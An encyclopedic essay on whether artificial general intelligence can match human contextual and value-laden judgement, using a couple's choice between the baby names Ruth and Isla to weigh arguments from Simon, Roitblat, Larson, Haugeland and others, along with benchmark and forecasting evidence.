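# Whether artificial general intelligence can match human judgement about context and values

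## What contextual and value-laden judgement is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can handle the range of intellectual problems people handle, although definitions differ on how wide that range is. Some of these problems have answers that anyone can check, such as whether a proof is valid or how a chess game ended. Others depend on the circumstances of the case and on what the people involved care about. Researchers and philosophers have disagreed for at least fifty years about whether AI systems can match human judgement on problems of the second kind.

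Contextual judgement is deciding what matters in a particular situation without being given a list of the relevant facts. A mechanic uses it when listening to an unfamiliar engine noise. Value-laden judgement requires stating or assuming what is good, fitting or important. Many everyday problems, such as naming a child, require both.

### Naming a child

Suppose two parents are expecting a daughter and have narrowed her name to two options. One is Ruth, after the father's mother, who died the year before. The other is Isla, which nobody in either family has had. A friend, a professional or a machine could contribute to this decision in several ways, some much harder than others.

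The easiest task is listing names that meet conditions the parents can state, such as length, origin or how the name sounds with the surname. Large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, usually with further training on human or machine feedback, do this readily. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT runs on such models. *New Parents Mocked for Letting ChatGPT Name Their Baby*, by the journalist Victor Tangermann, describes an American couple, Sarah and Stephen Winkler, who asked ChatGPT for boys' names that go well with their surname and then for a middle name. They named their son Hudson Oakley.

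Interpreting is a different task. It means saying what a name would express for these particular parents. The name Ruth could express gratitude to the woman who raised the father, or it could mean to the mother that his family comes first. The right reading depends on things like how the grandmother treated her daughter-in-law and whether the other grandmother expects the same honour. An interpretation can be wrong, and the parents can usually tell when it is.

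Advising parents adds a decision about what to tell them. For $49, a consultant at the baby-name site Nameberry will help parents decide between two names. Sophie Kihm, a consultant there who also trained as a therapist, told the University of Chicago Magazine that with most clients you can tell which name they want, and they only need to hear that it is OK. If she is right, good advice in a case like Ruth and Isla depends more on reading the parents' preference than on knowing about names.

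Finally, the parents have to choose the name as their own. They commit themselves to it and to their reasons, and they will have to explain both to their daughter. The criticism of the Winklers was mostly about this. Few critics thought Hudson was a bad name; according to Tangermann, their main complaint was that working out a name with another person is an important part of parenthood. The Polish technology site Spider's Web, in *ChatGPT wybrał imię dla dziecka. Internet zapłonął* (2026), added that ChatGPT bears neither the weight of the decision nor its consequences, and wondered what the parents would say if the boy asked where his name came from. An earlier dispute in Hong Kong was similar. In The Star's *‘Who’s the daddy?’* (2023), a husband got a series of Chinese names and their meanings from ChatGPT, including Yongyi, "brave and resolute", and thought they all sounded quite good.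 His wife liked none of them, but her complaint was that he did not care enough to think about it himself.

Kihm, a naming consultant, can list and interpret names and advise the parents, but like ChatGPT, she cannot choose a name as the parents' own, because the child is not hers. A machine's inability to do this is therefore no evidence that it is less intelligent than a person. It is fairer to compare AGI with a competent human outsider.

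A stronger objection also applies to interpreting and advising. The Italian site Punto Informatico, in *ChatGPT sceglie il nome del figlio, genitori derisi dal web*, pointed out that ChatGPT has no childhood memories and has never had a name that it loved or hated. The comparison with a consultant does not answer this objection, because Kihm has had a name all her life. Whether good advice requires such experience, or people just commonly learn to give it that way, is a separate question.

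The same tasks arise when an uncle asks a six-year-old what she wants to become and she says a bus driver. Listing the answers children commonly give is easy. Interpreting hers may require knowing that the driver on her route waits when she is late. An adviser might suggest that her parents ask her more about it or leave it alone. But only the girl can give the answer as her own. If she merely repeated a chatbot's answer, the uncle would not have learned what she wants, even if the words were the same.

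### Why these problems are hard to specify

The standard vocabulary comes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. His paper *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) asked whether some problems lack the structure that AI systems need to solve them. A well-structured problem has a stated goal, a fixed set of moves and a test for whether a solution is correct. In an ill-structured problem, the solver must work out at least one of these. Simon thought a formal definition was impossible, so he offered six requirements instead. A problem is well structured to the extent that it meets them, and the parents' choice falls well short on nearly all of them.

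| Simon's requirement | The choice between Ruth and Isla |
|---|---|
| A definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical process for applying it | The parents have no agreed test |
| A problem space that can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between | The two options are easy to represent; the goal is not |
| A representation of the possible moves, including those that the solver might merely consider | The parents can reopen the list at any time, or make Ruth a middle name |
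| A representation of all the knowledge that the solver can acquire about the problem | A relative's remark may turn out to matter |
| For action in the real world, a fully accurate model of its effects | Nobody knows what the name will mean to the daughter at fifteen |
| All of the above with practicable amounts of computation and search | The family history lies in several people's memories, and some of it surfaces by accident |

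Some tests for names do exist. In 2025 the registry office in Katowice, Poland, refused to register a child as Blik because officials held that it does not function as a personal name in Polish, Spider's Web reported. Such a rule can exclude names, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two acceptable ones.

The list of relevant facts is just as open-ended. In Michigan Public's *There's a story behind every baby name. Here are yours* (2021), the broadcaster Diana Opong recalled that after 41 weeks of pregnancy her family still had not agreed on a name. They waited to see the baby's face and chose Vivica a day after the birth. Other parents search the family tree, or check official statistics to avoid a trendy name. Nobody could have described the baby's face in a specification beforehand, and even afterwards it would be difficult to say which feature of it mattered.

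Simon did not regard any of this as a barrier for AI. He argued that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, and that nearly all real-world problems are ill structured until someone formalises them. Even chess is partly ill structured, because a player in a real game, unlike one analysing a position, cannot take a move back, and its consequences often differ from those the player foresaw.

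Simon's main example was an architect designing a house. At the start there is no definite test of a good design and no limit on the materials (Simon mentions ice and camel's hides). The architect makes the problem more definite by dividing the task. When working on the heating system, for instance, the architect recalls the need to consider a required temperature, the coldest expected weather and the heat loss through the walls. Handbooks, specialists and the client supply further requirements. At any given moment the architect is solving a fairly well-structured problem, though the design as a whole remains ill structured. Simon concluded that a machine could work in the same way, without new kinds of mechanisms, by alternating between a problem solver and a memory that keeps supplying new constraints. The evidence for this was limited in 1973, and he acknowledged that the programs of the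 time had no very large memory of this sort.

The account fits the parents up to a point. They too take up smaller questions, such as whether a cousin already has the name, and each one raises others. But with only two names left, the size of the search is hardly the main obstacle. The parents lack a shared standard. The architect can go back to the client, but the parents are themselves the clients, and they disagree and are partly discovering what they want as they talk.

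In the same year, two Berkeley professors of design and city planning started from disagreement of this kind. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of science. They held that policy problems have no definitive description and that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good. Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, lists Rittel and Webber's ten characteristics of a wicked problem. Several apply to a family as well as to a city: the problem is never definitely solved, solutions are good or bad instead of true or false, each attempt has consequences that nobody can reverse, and those who decide must answer for the outcome. For example, the parents can change their daughter's name later, but she will still have been called Isla until then. Simon's architect shows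 how a solver can make progress without a full specification, and Rittel and Webber's analysis helps to explain why two careful solvers may reach different answers without either having made a mistake.

This affects how researchers can measure AI systems. They compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. The scoring rule assumes that Simon's first requirement is met. It is easy to write a scoring rule for a list of names, and the parents' own verdict could serve as a standard for interpretations, but there is no standard for scoring the final choice between Ruth and Isla.

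### Terms that evaluate as they describe

Part of the difficulty is the parents' choice of words. The father says it would be ungrateful to pass over his mother's name. The mother finds Ruth severe, and he finds Isla pretentious. "Ungrateful" and "pretentious" express thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), with examples such as coward, lie, brutality and gratitude, although R. M. Hare had drawn a similar distinction between evaluative words in 1952. Williams called these concepts both "world-guided" and "action-guiding". The facts determine whether a thick concept applies. If the grandmother had abandoned her son, for example, the charge of ingratitude would make little sense. When the concept does apply, it often gives someone a reason to act, though other reasons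 may outweigh it. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, carry little description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, a bad act can count as selfish only if the agent also put herself first to some degree.

The philosopher John McDowell argued that such a concept cannot be split into a neutral description, which a machine could check, and a separate mark of approval or disapproval. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains his argument with the word "chaste". If a neutral description settled which cases are chaste, someone with no grasp of the sexual morality behind the word could learn the description and apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell thought that such an outsider could not do this, and he concluded that no neutral description settles which cases are chaste.

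The argument depends on the claim about the outsider, which many philosophers find plausible but which the argument does not prove. One gap, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a neutral pattern might coincide with the use of a word without being part of its meaning, much as water coincides with H<sub>2</sub>O, and a learner might pick it up from experience. If so, a machine learning system trained on a great many uses of "chaste" could in principle find a pattern that no speaker can state.

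Other philosophers accept that the outsider would fail but still think the two elements are distinct. Stephan Burton proposed that "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way, because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". Which instances are bad depends on the details of the case, so a checklist of neutral features would not be enough to determine where the word applies.

Williams himself took a middle position. He thought that an insightful observer can follow a community's use of a concept, anticipate it and even join in discussions about it, without sharing the community's values. The observer has to grasp the concept's evaluative point in imagination, and even then the concept may not really be the observer's own. A family friend who believes that nobody owes the dead a name can still predict that the father will call the choice of Isla ungrateful, and can explain why.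 The difference between understanding a value and holding it is also the difference between interpreting a name and choosing one. Williams had human observers in mind, who can draw on their own values to imagine other people's, and his argument leaves open whether a system without any values could do the same.

### Three claims about the limits of AI

People who say that AI cannot make judgements of this kind may mean that existing systems fail at them, that present methods will never succeed, or that no machine ever could. Tests can settle whether existing systems fail, though the result may change with the next model. Anyone who claims that present methods will never succeed has to explain why more data, training or computing power would not help. Anyone who claims that no machine ever could needs an argument about what machines are, and the failures of current systems are very weak evidence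 for that claim.

Shai Sachs's blog post *What AI can't do* (2021) mixes a claim about all AI with claims about particular methods and systems. Sachs proposed that AI "cannot, and never will be able to, properly name a thought". By naming a thought he meant finding a short phrase for a larger body of ideas, such as the title of a book or the name of a new science. He observed that there is no agreed measure of a good name, and he argued that algorithms do well only on material that resembles what already exists. He suggested that a title generator from the 1980s might have produced "Great Expectations" for the opening chapters of a Dickens novel, but probably not "Beloved" for Toni Morrison's. This supports at most a claim about methods that learn from existing texts. Sachs also doubted that an algorithm created in 2021 could keep up with later developments, which is a claim about one generation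 of systems. He conceded that his hypothesis is something like a tautology, in which case no machine's performance could count against it.

A claim that AGI is impossible can also depend on how AGI is defined. The Hinternet's *AGI Is Impossible* (2025) defined it as a system that can do any intellectual task a human can, and concluded that humans could never have one. A follow-up essay in The Hinternet accepted that defenders of AGI never mean this, and suggested that they instead define it as a system that could in principle learn any such task.

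Other critics claim much less. In *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat argues that AI research has concentrated on well-structured problems, and he expects computers to lag behind people "for some time" on problems that require creativity, common sense or divergent thinking. Simon held nearly the opposite of the claim about methods, since he thought mechanisms of the kind already available in 1973 would be sufficient.

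The story of Ruth and Isla is an illustration and cannot show which of these views is right, but it shows why each view must specify a task. "AI cannot name a child" is false if it refers to listing names. If it refers to choosing a name as one's own, it is true of both ChatGPT and Sophie Kihm. The claim is open to serious dispute if it refers to interpreting what a name would mean to a particular family and advising them well.

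## The argument that AI research studies the wrong problems

Roitblat, a data scientist, bases his doubts about AI on how AI systems come to solve problems. In his account, people do the hard part by deciding what the problem is and what would count as solving it, and the machine then completes a calculation. Parents torn between Ruth and Isla are still working out what their problem is. If Roitblat is right, they need the kind of help that AI systems are least able to give.

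He made the argument at length in his book *Algorithms Are Not Enough* (2020). Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, extended it to large language models. It has five premises:

1. A generally intelligent system must cover the full range of problems that people solve.
2. AI systems have succeeded on well-structured problems, and many human problems are of other kinds.
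3. When an AI system appears to solve an ill-structured problem, people have first turned it into a well-structured one by supplying a representation, a goal and a way to evaluate the results.
4. The machine then only adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output.
5. A correct answer does not reveal how the system arrived at it.

Roitblat uses "range" to mean kinds of problem. A pocket calculator can solve an almost unlimited number of problems, but they are all of one type.

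He concludes that the success of current systems is no evidence of general intelligence, and that these systems, and any foreseeable ones like them, cannot achieve it. The fifth premise supports only the first conclusion, since a test that cannot confirm general intelligence cannot rule it out either. The second conclusion depends on the other four premises, and above all on what people and machines each contribute.

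### What people contribute

Roitblat lists seventeen things that people provide when a generative AI model solves a problem. They fall into four groups.

| Group | Human contributions |
|---|---|
| Material to learn from | Training data; human feedback for reinforcement learning |
| Design of the network | Number of layers; types of layers; connection patterns; activation functions; number of attention heads; context size; representation of words as tokens and vectors |
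| Training | Training task; training regimen for each layer; method for optimising parameters; measures and criteria of progress; rules for changing parameters in response to human feedback |
| Use | Selection of problems; prompt; temperature and other settings |

His list for the machine has one item, adjusting parameters through gradient descent. The computer measures the model's error on some training examples, calculates how the error would change with each parameter, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the measure of error, ∇L is its slope and η is the step size. People choose L, η, the data and the design of the network.

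Roitblat calls this dependence on people anthropogenic debt. To be generally intelligent, a system would have to overcome the debt by creating its own representations and ways of evaluating success. One of his examples is chess, where expert play by computers was practically impossible until someone, perhaps Adriaan de Groot or Claude Shannon, thought of representing the game as a tree of moves and replies. After that, people only had to find better ways of searching the tree and enough computing power to do it. Roitblat compares crediting the machine with intelligence to crediting someone with running a marathon after they drove nearly the whole course and walked across the finishing line.

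The list is less damaging than its length suggests, because people make most of these choices once for a whole system. ChatGPT's developers, for example, did not choose its number of layers to answer a parent's question about the names Ruth and Isla. A parent who asks that question supplies the problem and the prompt, and would have to tell a human consultant much the same things. For general intelligence, the important question is how much help people must give with each new problem.

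People sometimes give a language model a lot of help through the prompt. Roitblat cites a 2024 clinical trial by Goh and colleagues, which compared the diagnoses of a language model working alone with those of physicians, some of whom could consult the model. The researchers had spent a long time refining the model's prompt, while the physicians wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat attributes the model's better performance to the prompt. This is plausible, although the physicians may also have disregarded good answers.

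The fourth premise has a different weakness. It fails to distinguish how a model acquires its abilities from what it can do with them. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters during training. When a parent later asks about a name, the parameters normally stay fixed, and the trained network computes an answer. Even if Roitblat is right that parameter adjustment cannot solve every kind of problem, a system produced by parameter adjustment need not have the same limits. Natural selection, for example, proceeds by small changes without any understanding of problems, but it produced people who understand some of them.

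People also get many of their representations from evolution and culture rather than from their own thinking. *Why AI can't solve unknown problems* (TechTalks, 2021) quotes passages from the 2020 book in which Roitblat himself observes that evolution equipped human brains to recognise faces and judge distances. Culture supplies much of the rest. The parents, for example, did not invent the custom of naming a child after a grandmother, or the concept of gratitude that makes the father want to follow it.

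Roitblat could answer that people created these customs and concepts at some point, whereas designers fix in advance what a neural network can represent. He rejects the common claim that deep learning networks learn their own representations, arguing that a network's structure determines which ones it can derive. But the anatomy of the brain presumably limits human thought as well. Moreover, new representations are created by many people over many generations, and a person who has never created one still counts as generally intelligent. It would be fairer to require an AI system to recognize when a representation is not working and find or make a better one.

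### Problems that require insight

Insight problems directly test the ability to represent a problem differently. They become easy once the solver finds the right representation, but the solver sees little sign of progress before then. Roitblat contrasts them with path problems, in which the solver starts with a representation, a goal and a set of moves, and can usually judge how close the goal is, as most machine learning algorithms need to do.

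His main example is the mutilated checkerboard. An ordinary board has 64 squares, 32 red and 32 black, and 32 dominoes can cover it if each covers two adjacent squares. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left after two diagonally opposite corners, both red, are cut off. The totals seem to allow it, since 31 × 2 = 62.

One approach is to try every arrangement. The full board alone has over 12 million complete coverings, too many for a person to try, but a fast computer might check every possibility on the mutilated board and find that none works. The colouring argument is much shorter. Adjacent squares have different colours, so each domino covers one red square and one black square, and 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. The mutilated board has 30 red squares and 32 black ones, so no arrangement can work.

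The colouring argument is also more general. On a larger board, an exhaustive search has to start again with far more arrangements. The colouring argument applies immediately to any board with an even number n of squares on each side. Removing two red corners leaves n²/2 − 2 red squares and n²/2 black ones, and these numbers are never equal. (The argument works only in one direction: a board with equal numbers of each colour may still be impossible to cover.)

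Roitblat borrows a comparison from the psychologists Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, in which someone looking for a diamond in a huge dark room may do better to stop groping for it and look for the light switch. He holds that current AI models can do either, but can change from one to the other only if their designers have provided for both. He accepts that a language model can repeat the colouring argument, because people have published it, but denies that such a model could solve an insight problem whose answer nobody yet knows. The mathematical results that AI companies announced in 2026 challenge this claim.

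The checkerboard problem meets Simon's first requirement for a well-structured problem, because anyone can test a proposed covering by looking at it. Other insight problems also have answers that are easy to check. In one of Roitblat's examples, a drawer contains black and brown socks in a ratio of five to four, and the question is how many socks you must take out to be certain of a matching pair. Many educated people try to calculate the answer from the ratio, which is irrelevant. Three socks are always enough, because with only two colours at least two of them must match.

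Naming a child can involve a change of representation too. A relative might point out that the girl could have both names, and the parents might stop seeing the matter as a contest between two families. But they have no test like counting red and black squares to check whether this is a good solution or a way of avoiding a quarrel. A system could therefore become excellent at insight problems and remain a poor adviser to parents. An adviser could also be good at helping parents but poor at insight problems, since the work of a naming consultant like Sophie Kihm doesn't require the colouring argument.

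Roitblat discusses problems without agreed answers, which he calls vexatious. One example is how to protect Venice from flooding. People can disagree about whether to raise the city, install barriers at the entrance to the lagoon or reduce carbon in the atmosphere. He adds that ordinary people face smaller problems of this sort every day. However, nearly all the cases he works out in detail have checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about how machines would handle a dispute over values.

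Bongard problems come somewhat closer to the parents' situation, because the solver has to find a concept that nobody has listed in advance. Mikhail Bongard devised the original 100 as part of his research on computer vision. Each problem has two sets of six simple line drawings, and the task is to identify a feature that all the drawings in the first set share and none in the second have.

In 2018 a developer named Kharagorgiev applied deep learning to these problems. He first trained a network on a million images built from 24 basic shapes, including circles, ellipses and quadrangles. He then showed the system five drawings from each set and had it choose which of two further drawings matched the concept in the first set. This turned an open-ended search into a choice between two pictures, which a random guess gets right half the time, and the system never had to state the concept.

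Roitblat concludes that the intelligence in this case came largely from Kharagorgiev. This seems fair, and Kharagorgiev claimed success only in "simplified classification form". One could simplify the naming problem in the same way, by collecting parents' ratings of names and training a model to predict them. The model might predict the ratings well without being able to explain what Ruth would mean to the mother. But Kharagorgiev's example is weak evidence about AI systems in general. It shows what one developer found feasible in 2018, and a model that accepts images and answers in words can at least attempt Bongard's original task.

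### What a test score can show

Even if such a model succeeded, Roitblat would not accept this as evidence of general intelligence. He argues that inferring general intelligence from a test score commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The inference starts from the premise that a system with general intelligence will pass the test, and concludes that a system that passed must have general intelligence. This is invalid because something else might explain the result, just as knowing that the cookies are missing from the jar, in his example, does not reveal who took them.

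The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every course that a conversation of limited length could take, and looks up the next one. It would converse as well as a person, which was the test Alan Turing had proposed for machines, but the intelligence would belong to the people who had written the replies.

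Roitblat applies this argument to benchmarks. One of them, WinoGrande, grew out of a test of common sense called the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses sentences with ambiguous pronouns. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators. The challenge's designers thought only common sense could supply the answer. Roitblat objects that "feared" may occur more often near words like "councilmen". By the time he wrote, ten models using different methods had scored above 85% on WinoGrande, so the score alone does not identify the method.

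Roitblat's objection to another benchmark, ARC-AGI, is less convincing. François Chollet created it in 2019 to test abstraction and reasoning. A few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a rule for turning one grid into another, and the system has to apply the rule to a new grid. Roitblat thinks developers could plausibly generate all the grids that fit the test's constraints, employ people to label the rules, and have a model report the labels. But a grid can have 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours for each cell, so there are 10<sup>900</sup> grids of the largest size alone. Only a tiny fraction would make sensible puzzles, though Roitblat does not estimate how many, and people could label them all only if that fraction were almost inconceivably small.

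Block's machine would be impossibly large for the same reason. This does not weaken his argument about what intelligence is, which needs only an example that is possible in principle. But Roitblat needs to explain an actual model's score, so he needs a method the model could have used. More realistically, the model may have learned a limited set of rules from many labelled puzzles. Researchers can check this by giving it puzzles with unfamiliar rules.

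Such checks are the main reply to the charge of fallacy. An inference from test results to general intelligence is inductive, which means that the results are supposed to make the conclusion more probable without proving it. Scientists reason in this way all the time. Let G be the hypothesis that a system solves problems by a general method, and M the hypothesis that it relies on memorised answers. When the system passes a test, the odds change as follows:

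odds of G against M after the test = odds before the test × P(pass | G) / P(pass | M)

If the answers were in the training data, a pass is likely under both hypotheses, so the fraction is about 1 and the result is uninformative. Roitblat rightly makes this point about published benchmarks. But suppose examiners write entirely new questions, which a general solver would pass 90% of the time and a memoriser 1% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds of G by 90. Someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against G would still be at about 11 to 1 against. A pass on a second, independent test would bring the odds to about 8 to 1 in favour.

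Real cases are harder because there are more than two hypotheses and benchmarks often resemble one another. But researchers can design questions that a system would answer differently depending on which explanation is correct. For example, in "The demonstrators declined the councilmen's invitation because they feared violence", a system that relied on an association between "feared" and "councilmen" would wrongly take "they" to mean the councilmen.

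Roitblat apparently accepts this in principle. He calls for careful experiments to test whether a competence is general, and compares them to earlier research on whether animals had learned concepts or only specific associations. His criticism is therefore of existing benchmarks. A better test of interpreting names would use families whose stories have never been published and have the parents judge the interpretations.

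### Larson on finding explanations

Erik Larson, who trained as a philosopher and a programmer, makes a related argument in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). According to Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence*, a sympathetic review by the mathematician and intelligent-design advocate William Dembski, Larson thinks that computer science has no adequate way to represent abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Deduction is working out what follows from given premises, induction is generalising from cases, and abduction is looking for a hypothesis that would explain a fact. The number of possible hypotheses is practically infinite, yet people pick out the few that are relevant. Larson argues that no combination of deduction and induction can do this.

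Interpreting a reaction to a name often requires abduction, or inferring a likely explanation from what is observed. Suppose the mother goes quiet whenever the father mentions the name Ruth. She may dislike the sound of it, resent her mother-in-law, or wonder why nobody has proposed her own mother's name. A friend would think of such reasons at once, without first having to rule out irrelevant details such as the weather.

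Larson's argument is hard to reconcile with Roitblat's charge of fallacy. Researchers who attribute a test score to general intelligence are using abduction, since they are looking for the best explanation of the score. Every abductive inference has the form that logicians call affirming the consequent, so if that form were enough to discredit theirs, it would also discredit the reasoning that Larson considers essential to human intelligence. It makes more sense to ask whether the researchers have considered the right alternative explanations, and Roitblat's examples help with that question.

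Some of the evidence for Larson's position is outdated. The Mind Matters review states that machines do no better than chance on Winograd schemas, which is hard to reconcile with the scores above 85% that Roitblat reports for WinoGrande. Critics can no longer cite failure on such sentences as evidence that models don't use abduction, though the high scores don't prove that they do. Nobody knows how to write a program for abduction, but models might still learn it, as they learned to produce grammatical English from text without anyone programming in the rules.

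### Whether AGI is unlikely

Neither critic says that AGI is impossible. According to Mind Matters, Larson argues only that there is no reason to regard it as inevitable. Penguin describes Roitblat's 2020 book as explaining how AGI "may be possible". In 2025 Roitblat still thought general intelligence might be achievable, but only with inventions and discoveries that nobody has made and perhaps nobody ever will. He thinks their timing is very hard to predict, and that once researchers have the necessary insights, general intelligence may be only a small step away.

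This argument does not show that AGI is unlikely. Roitblat would also need to specify a period and give a reason to expect that the needed discoveries will not come within it. If progress depends on unpredictable insights, the lack of one so far is weak evidence about the next twenty years. Researchers may also turn to ill-structured problems, perhaps because critics like Roitblat persuade them to.

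Many researchers share his doubts about present methods. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), more than 75% of those who answered thought that scaling up present methods would probably not lead to AGI, Fortune (2025) reported. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had said much the same about scaling up large language models. The survey accompanied a report by a panel of 24 AI researchers. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people took part, 67% of whom worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, meaning robots and other systems that act in the physical world. The three-quarters figure may therefore be based on considerably fewer than 475 responses.

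The question was also narrower than whether AGI is likely, since someone who expects scaling to fail may expect another approach to succeed. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit facts and rules. This is a view about how to build such a system. The AAAI panel's chapter on embodied AI reported no intrinsic obstacles so far to building agents with human-level performance. New York Times passages reposted in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* describe a similar position, that AGI needs a new idea, which could arrive tomorrow but would then take the industry years to develop.

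AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A year later the median was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of this research, warns that answers vary substantially with the wording of the question and that experts have no track record in predicting AGI. Experts also disagree widely. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

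The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a newer forecast, based on a survey in April and May 2026. The institute asked its panellists how likely it was that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. The median year among superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting other events, was 2047. These answers are compatible with Roitblat's view that AGI requires new discoveries, but they contradict the claim that AGI is unlikely this century.

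The definition required AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Taken literally, that includes therapists and naming consultants, so the forecast covers much judgement that depends on context and values. However, the panellists were predicting their own future agreement that AGI exists, and Roitblat's warning about tests applies to them too. They could agree because of impressive scores on well-structured problems, without anyone having checked how well the system advises parents.

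## The argument that judgement requires having something at stake

Roitblat and Larson think AI systems lack ways of reasoning that somebody may yet invent. Other critics say the systems lack a stake in the outcome, rather than a way of reasoning. They argue that judging a situation largely means recognising what matters in it, and that nothing matters to a machine because it has nothing to lose. If a friend talks the parents into choosing Isla and the father comes to regret it, she will feel bad and the parents may stop asking for her advice, but nothing like that happens to ChatGPT.

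The argument has five steps:

1. To judge a particular situation, one has to tell what matters in it.
2. Only a being to which things matter can do this.
3. Things matter only to a being with a life of its own, among others who care and who hold it to account.
4. No AI system has such a life.
5. Therefore no AI system can judge. At most it can produce the words that someone with judgement would have used.

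The second step has two possible meanings. It may be a definition of judgement under which even faultless advice from a machine would not qualify, much as a perfect forgery of a banknote is not money. Or it may be a prediction that a machine's advice will go wrong where a caring person's would not. Tests can refute only the prediction, and parents who want good advice have little reason to care whether it counts as judgement.

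The critics' claim has to be that a judge needs a life in which some things matter, and must care about getting the case at hand right. It cannot be that people judge better the more they stand to gain or lose from the outcome. Courts generally bar judges from cases in which they have a personal interest, and the father, who has the most at stake in the name Ruth, may be the worst person to say what it would mean to his wife.

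### Choosing and calculating

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, gave one version of the argument in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. According to Just Tech's summary of the same name, he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is a computation, which people can ultimately program. Choosing is the product of judgement, which includes non-mathematical things such as emotions.

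A program could decide between Ruth and Isla in this sense. Suppose it gives Ruth 9 points for family connection and 4 for freshness, and gives Isla 2 and 9. If family connection has weight w and freshness has weight 1 − w, Ruth wins when 9w + 4(1 − w) > 2w + 9(1 − w), which simplifies to w > 5/12. The arithmetic is easy, but the parents disagree about what w should be. A more capable program might estimate each parent's weight from how they talk, but somebody would still have to choose which weight to use.

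A column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM describes this further step as a commitment. When people make promises, they stake something on the future, and others may resent it if they fail to deliver. A language model can write the words of a promise and keep a record of who promised what. But it has no relationships that a broken promise would harm, and when it causes damage, people blame its designers.

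In *Where Turing Tests Go Wrong* (2021), Alan Jacobs borrows an argument from C. S. Lewis about prayer. Lewis objected to experiments in which volunteers would pray for some patients and not for others. He argued that volunteers who want to find out what happens are not aiming for the patients' recovery, so they are saying prayers without praying. Jacobs suspects that conversing differs in the same way from producing a plausible imitation of conversation.

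This is a good account of what it takes to choose a name as one's own. Parents who picked Ruth only to finish a form would not have named their daughter out of gratitude. But the comparison doesn't extend to interpretation. A translator with no religious belief can translate a prayer, explain what the worshipper is asking for, and notice when another translator makes a mistake. Similarly, an outsider may be able to explain what this family would express by choosing the name Ruth, even with nothing of their own to express.

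Advice falls in between. A friend who says "I'd choose Ruth" is vouching for the choice, but a machine with no stake cannot vouch for anything. The parents might still find its suggestion useful, as they might one from a book whose author had never heard of them.

### Whether understanding requires caring

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that even understanding requires having something at stake. His best-known remark is that "the trouble with Artificial Intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". The philosopher William Hasselberger quotes it in *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* (The New Atlantis, 2021), his review of Larson's book, along with one of Haugeland's examples: "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammatically, "it" could be the bathtub, but listeners take it to be the raincoat, usually without noticing the ambiguity, because they know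 why people put raincoats in bathtubs.

Haugeland argued in 1979 that understanding everyday English does not differ in kind from appreciating literature, because ordinary conversation is full of "life and all its meanings". He later wrote that an adequate model of human understanding would need a sense of itself as somebody, with a complete life that it cares about.

The raincoat sentence resembles the Winograd schemas, and many language models now do well on such sentences, though they presumably have no stake in staying dry. If Haugeland was right that literature is not different in kind from such sentences, the models' success should make it more likely that machines can interpret literature too. His defenders can reply that the models resolve the pronoun without understanding the sentence. But then the argument is about what counts as understanding, and it no longer predicts which sentences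 machines will get wrong.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher of computing Brian Cantwell Smith built on Haugeland's remark. He used "reckoning" for the calculation that computers excel at, and reserved "judgement" for dispassionate thought that is grounded in ethical commitment and appropriate to the situation. On his account, a system that judges cares whether its representations are true of the world and holds itself responsible for correcting them. For example, if a naming consultant has noted that the mother doesn't mind the name Ruth, but then hears her voice tighten at it, a consultant who cares about the family will doubt the note. Cantwell Smith was criticising the AI techniques of his time and the proposals for improving them, and did not claim that no machine could ever judge.

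His distinction suggests that a system which only reckons should tend to keep a tidy description of a family even when the evidence contradicts it, and researchers could test this. If a system reliably noticed the conflict and asked the mother about it, then either it cares or this part of judgement does not require caring. The second conclusion is easier to accept, since software can check its records against new evidence without caring about anything. A failure would not prove much either, because people who care deeply also cling to their first impressions.

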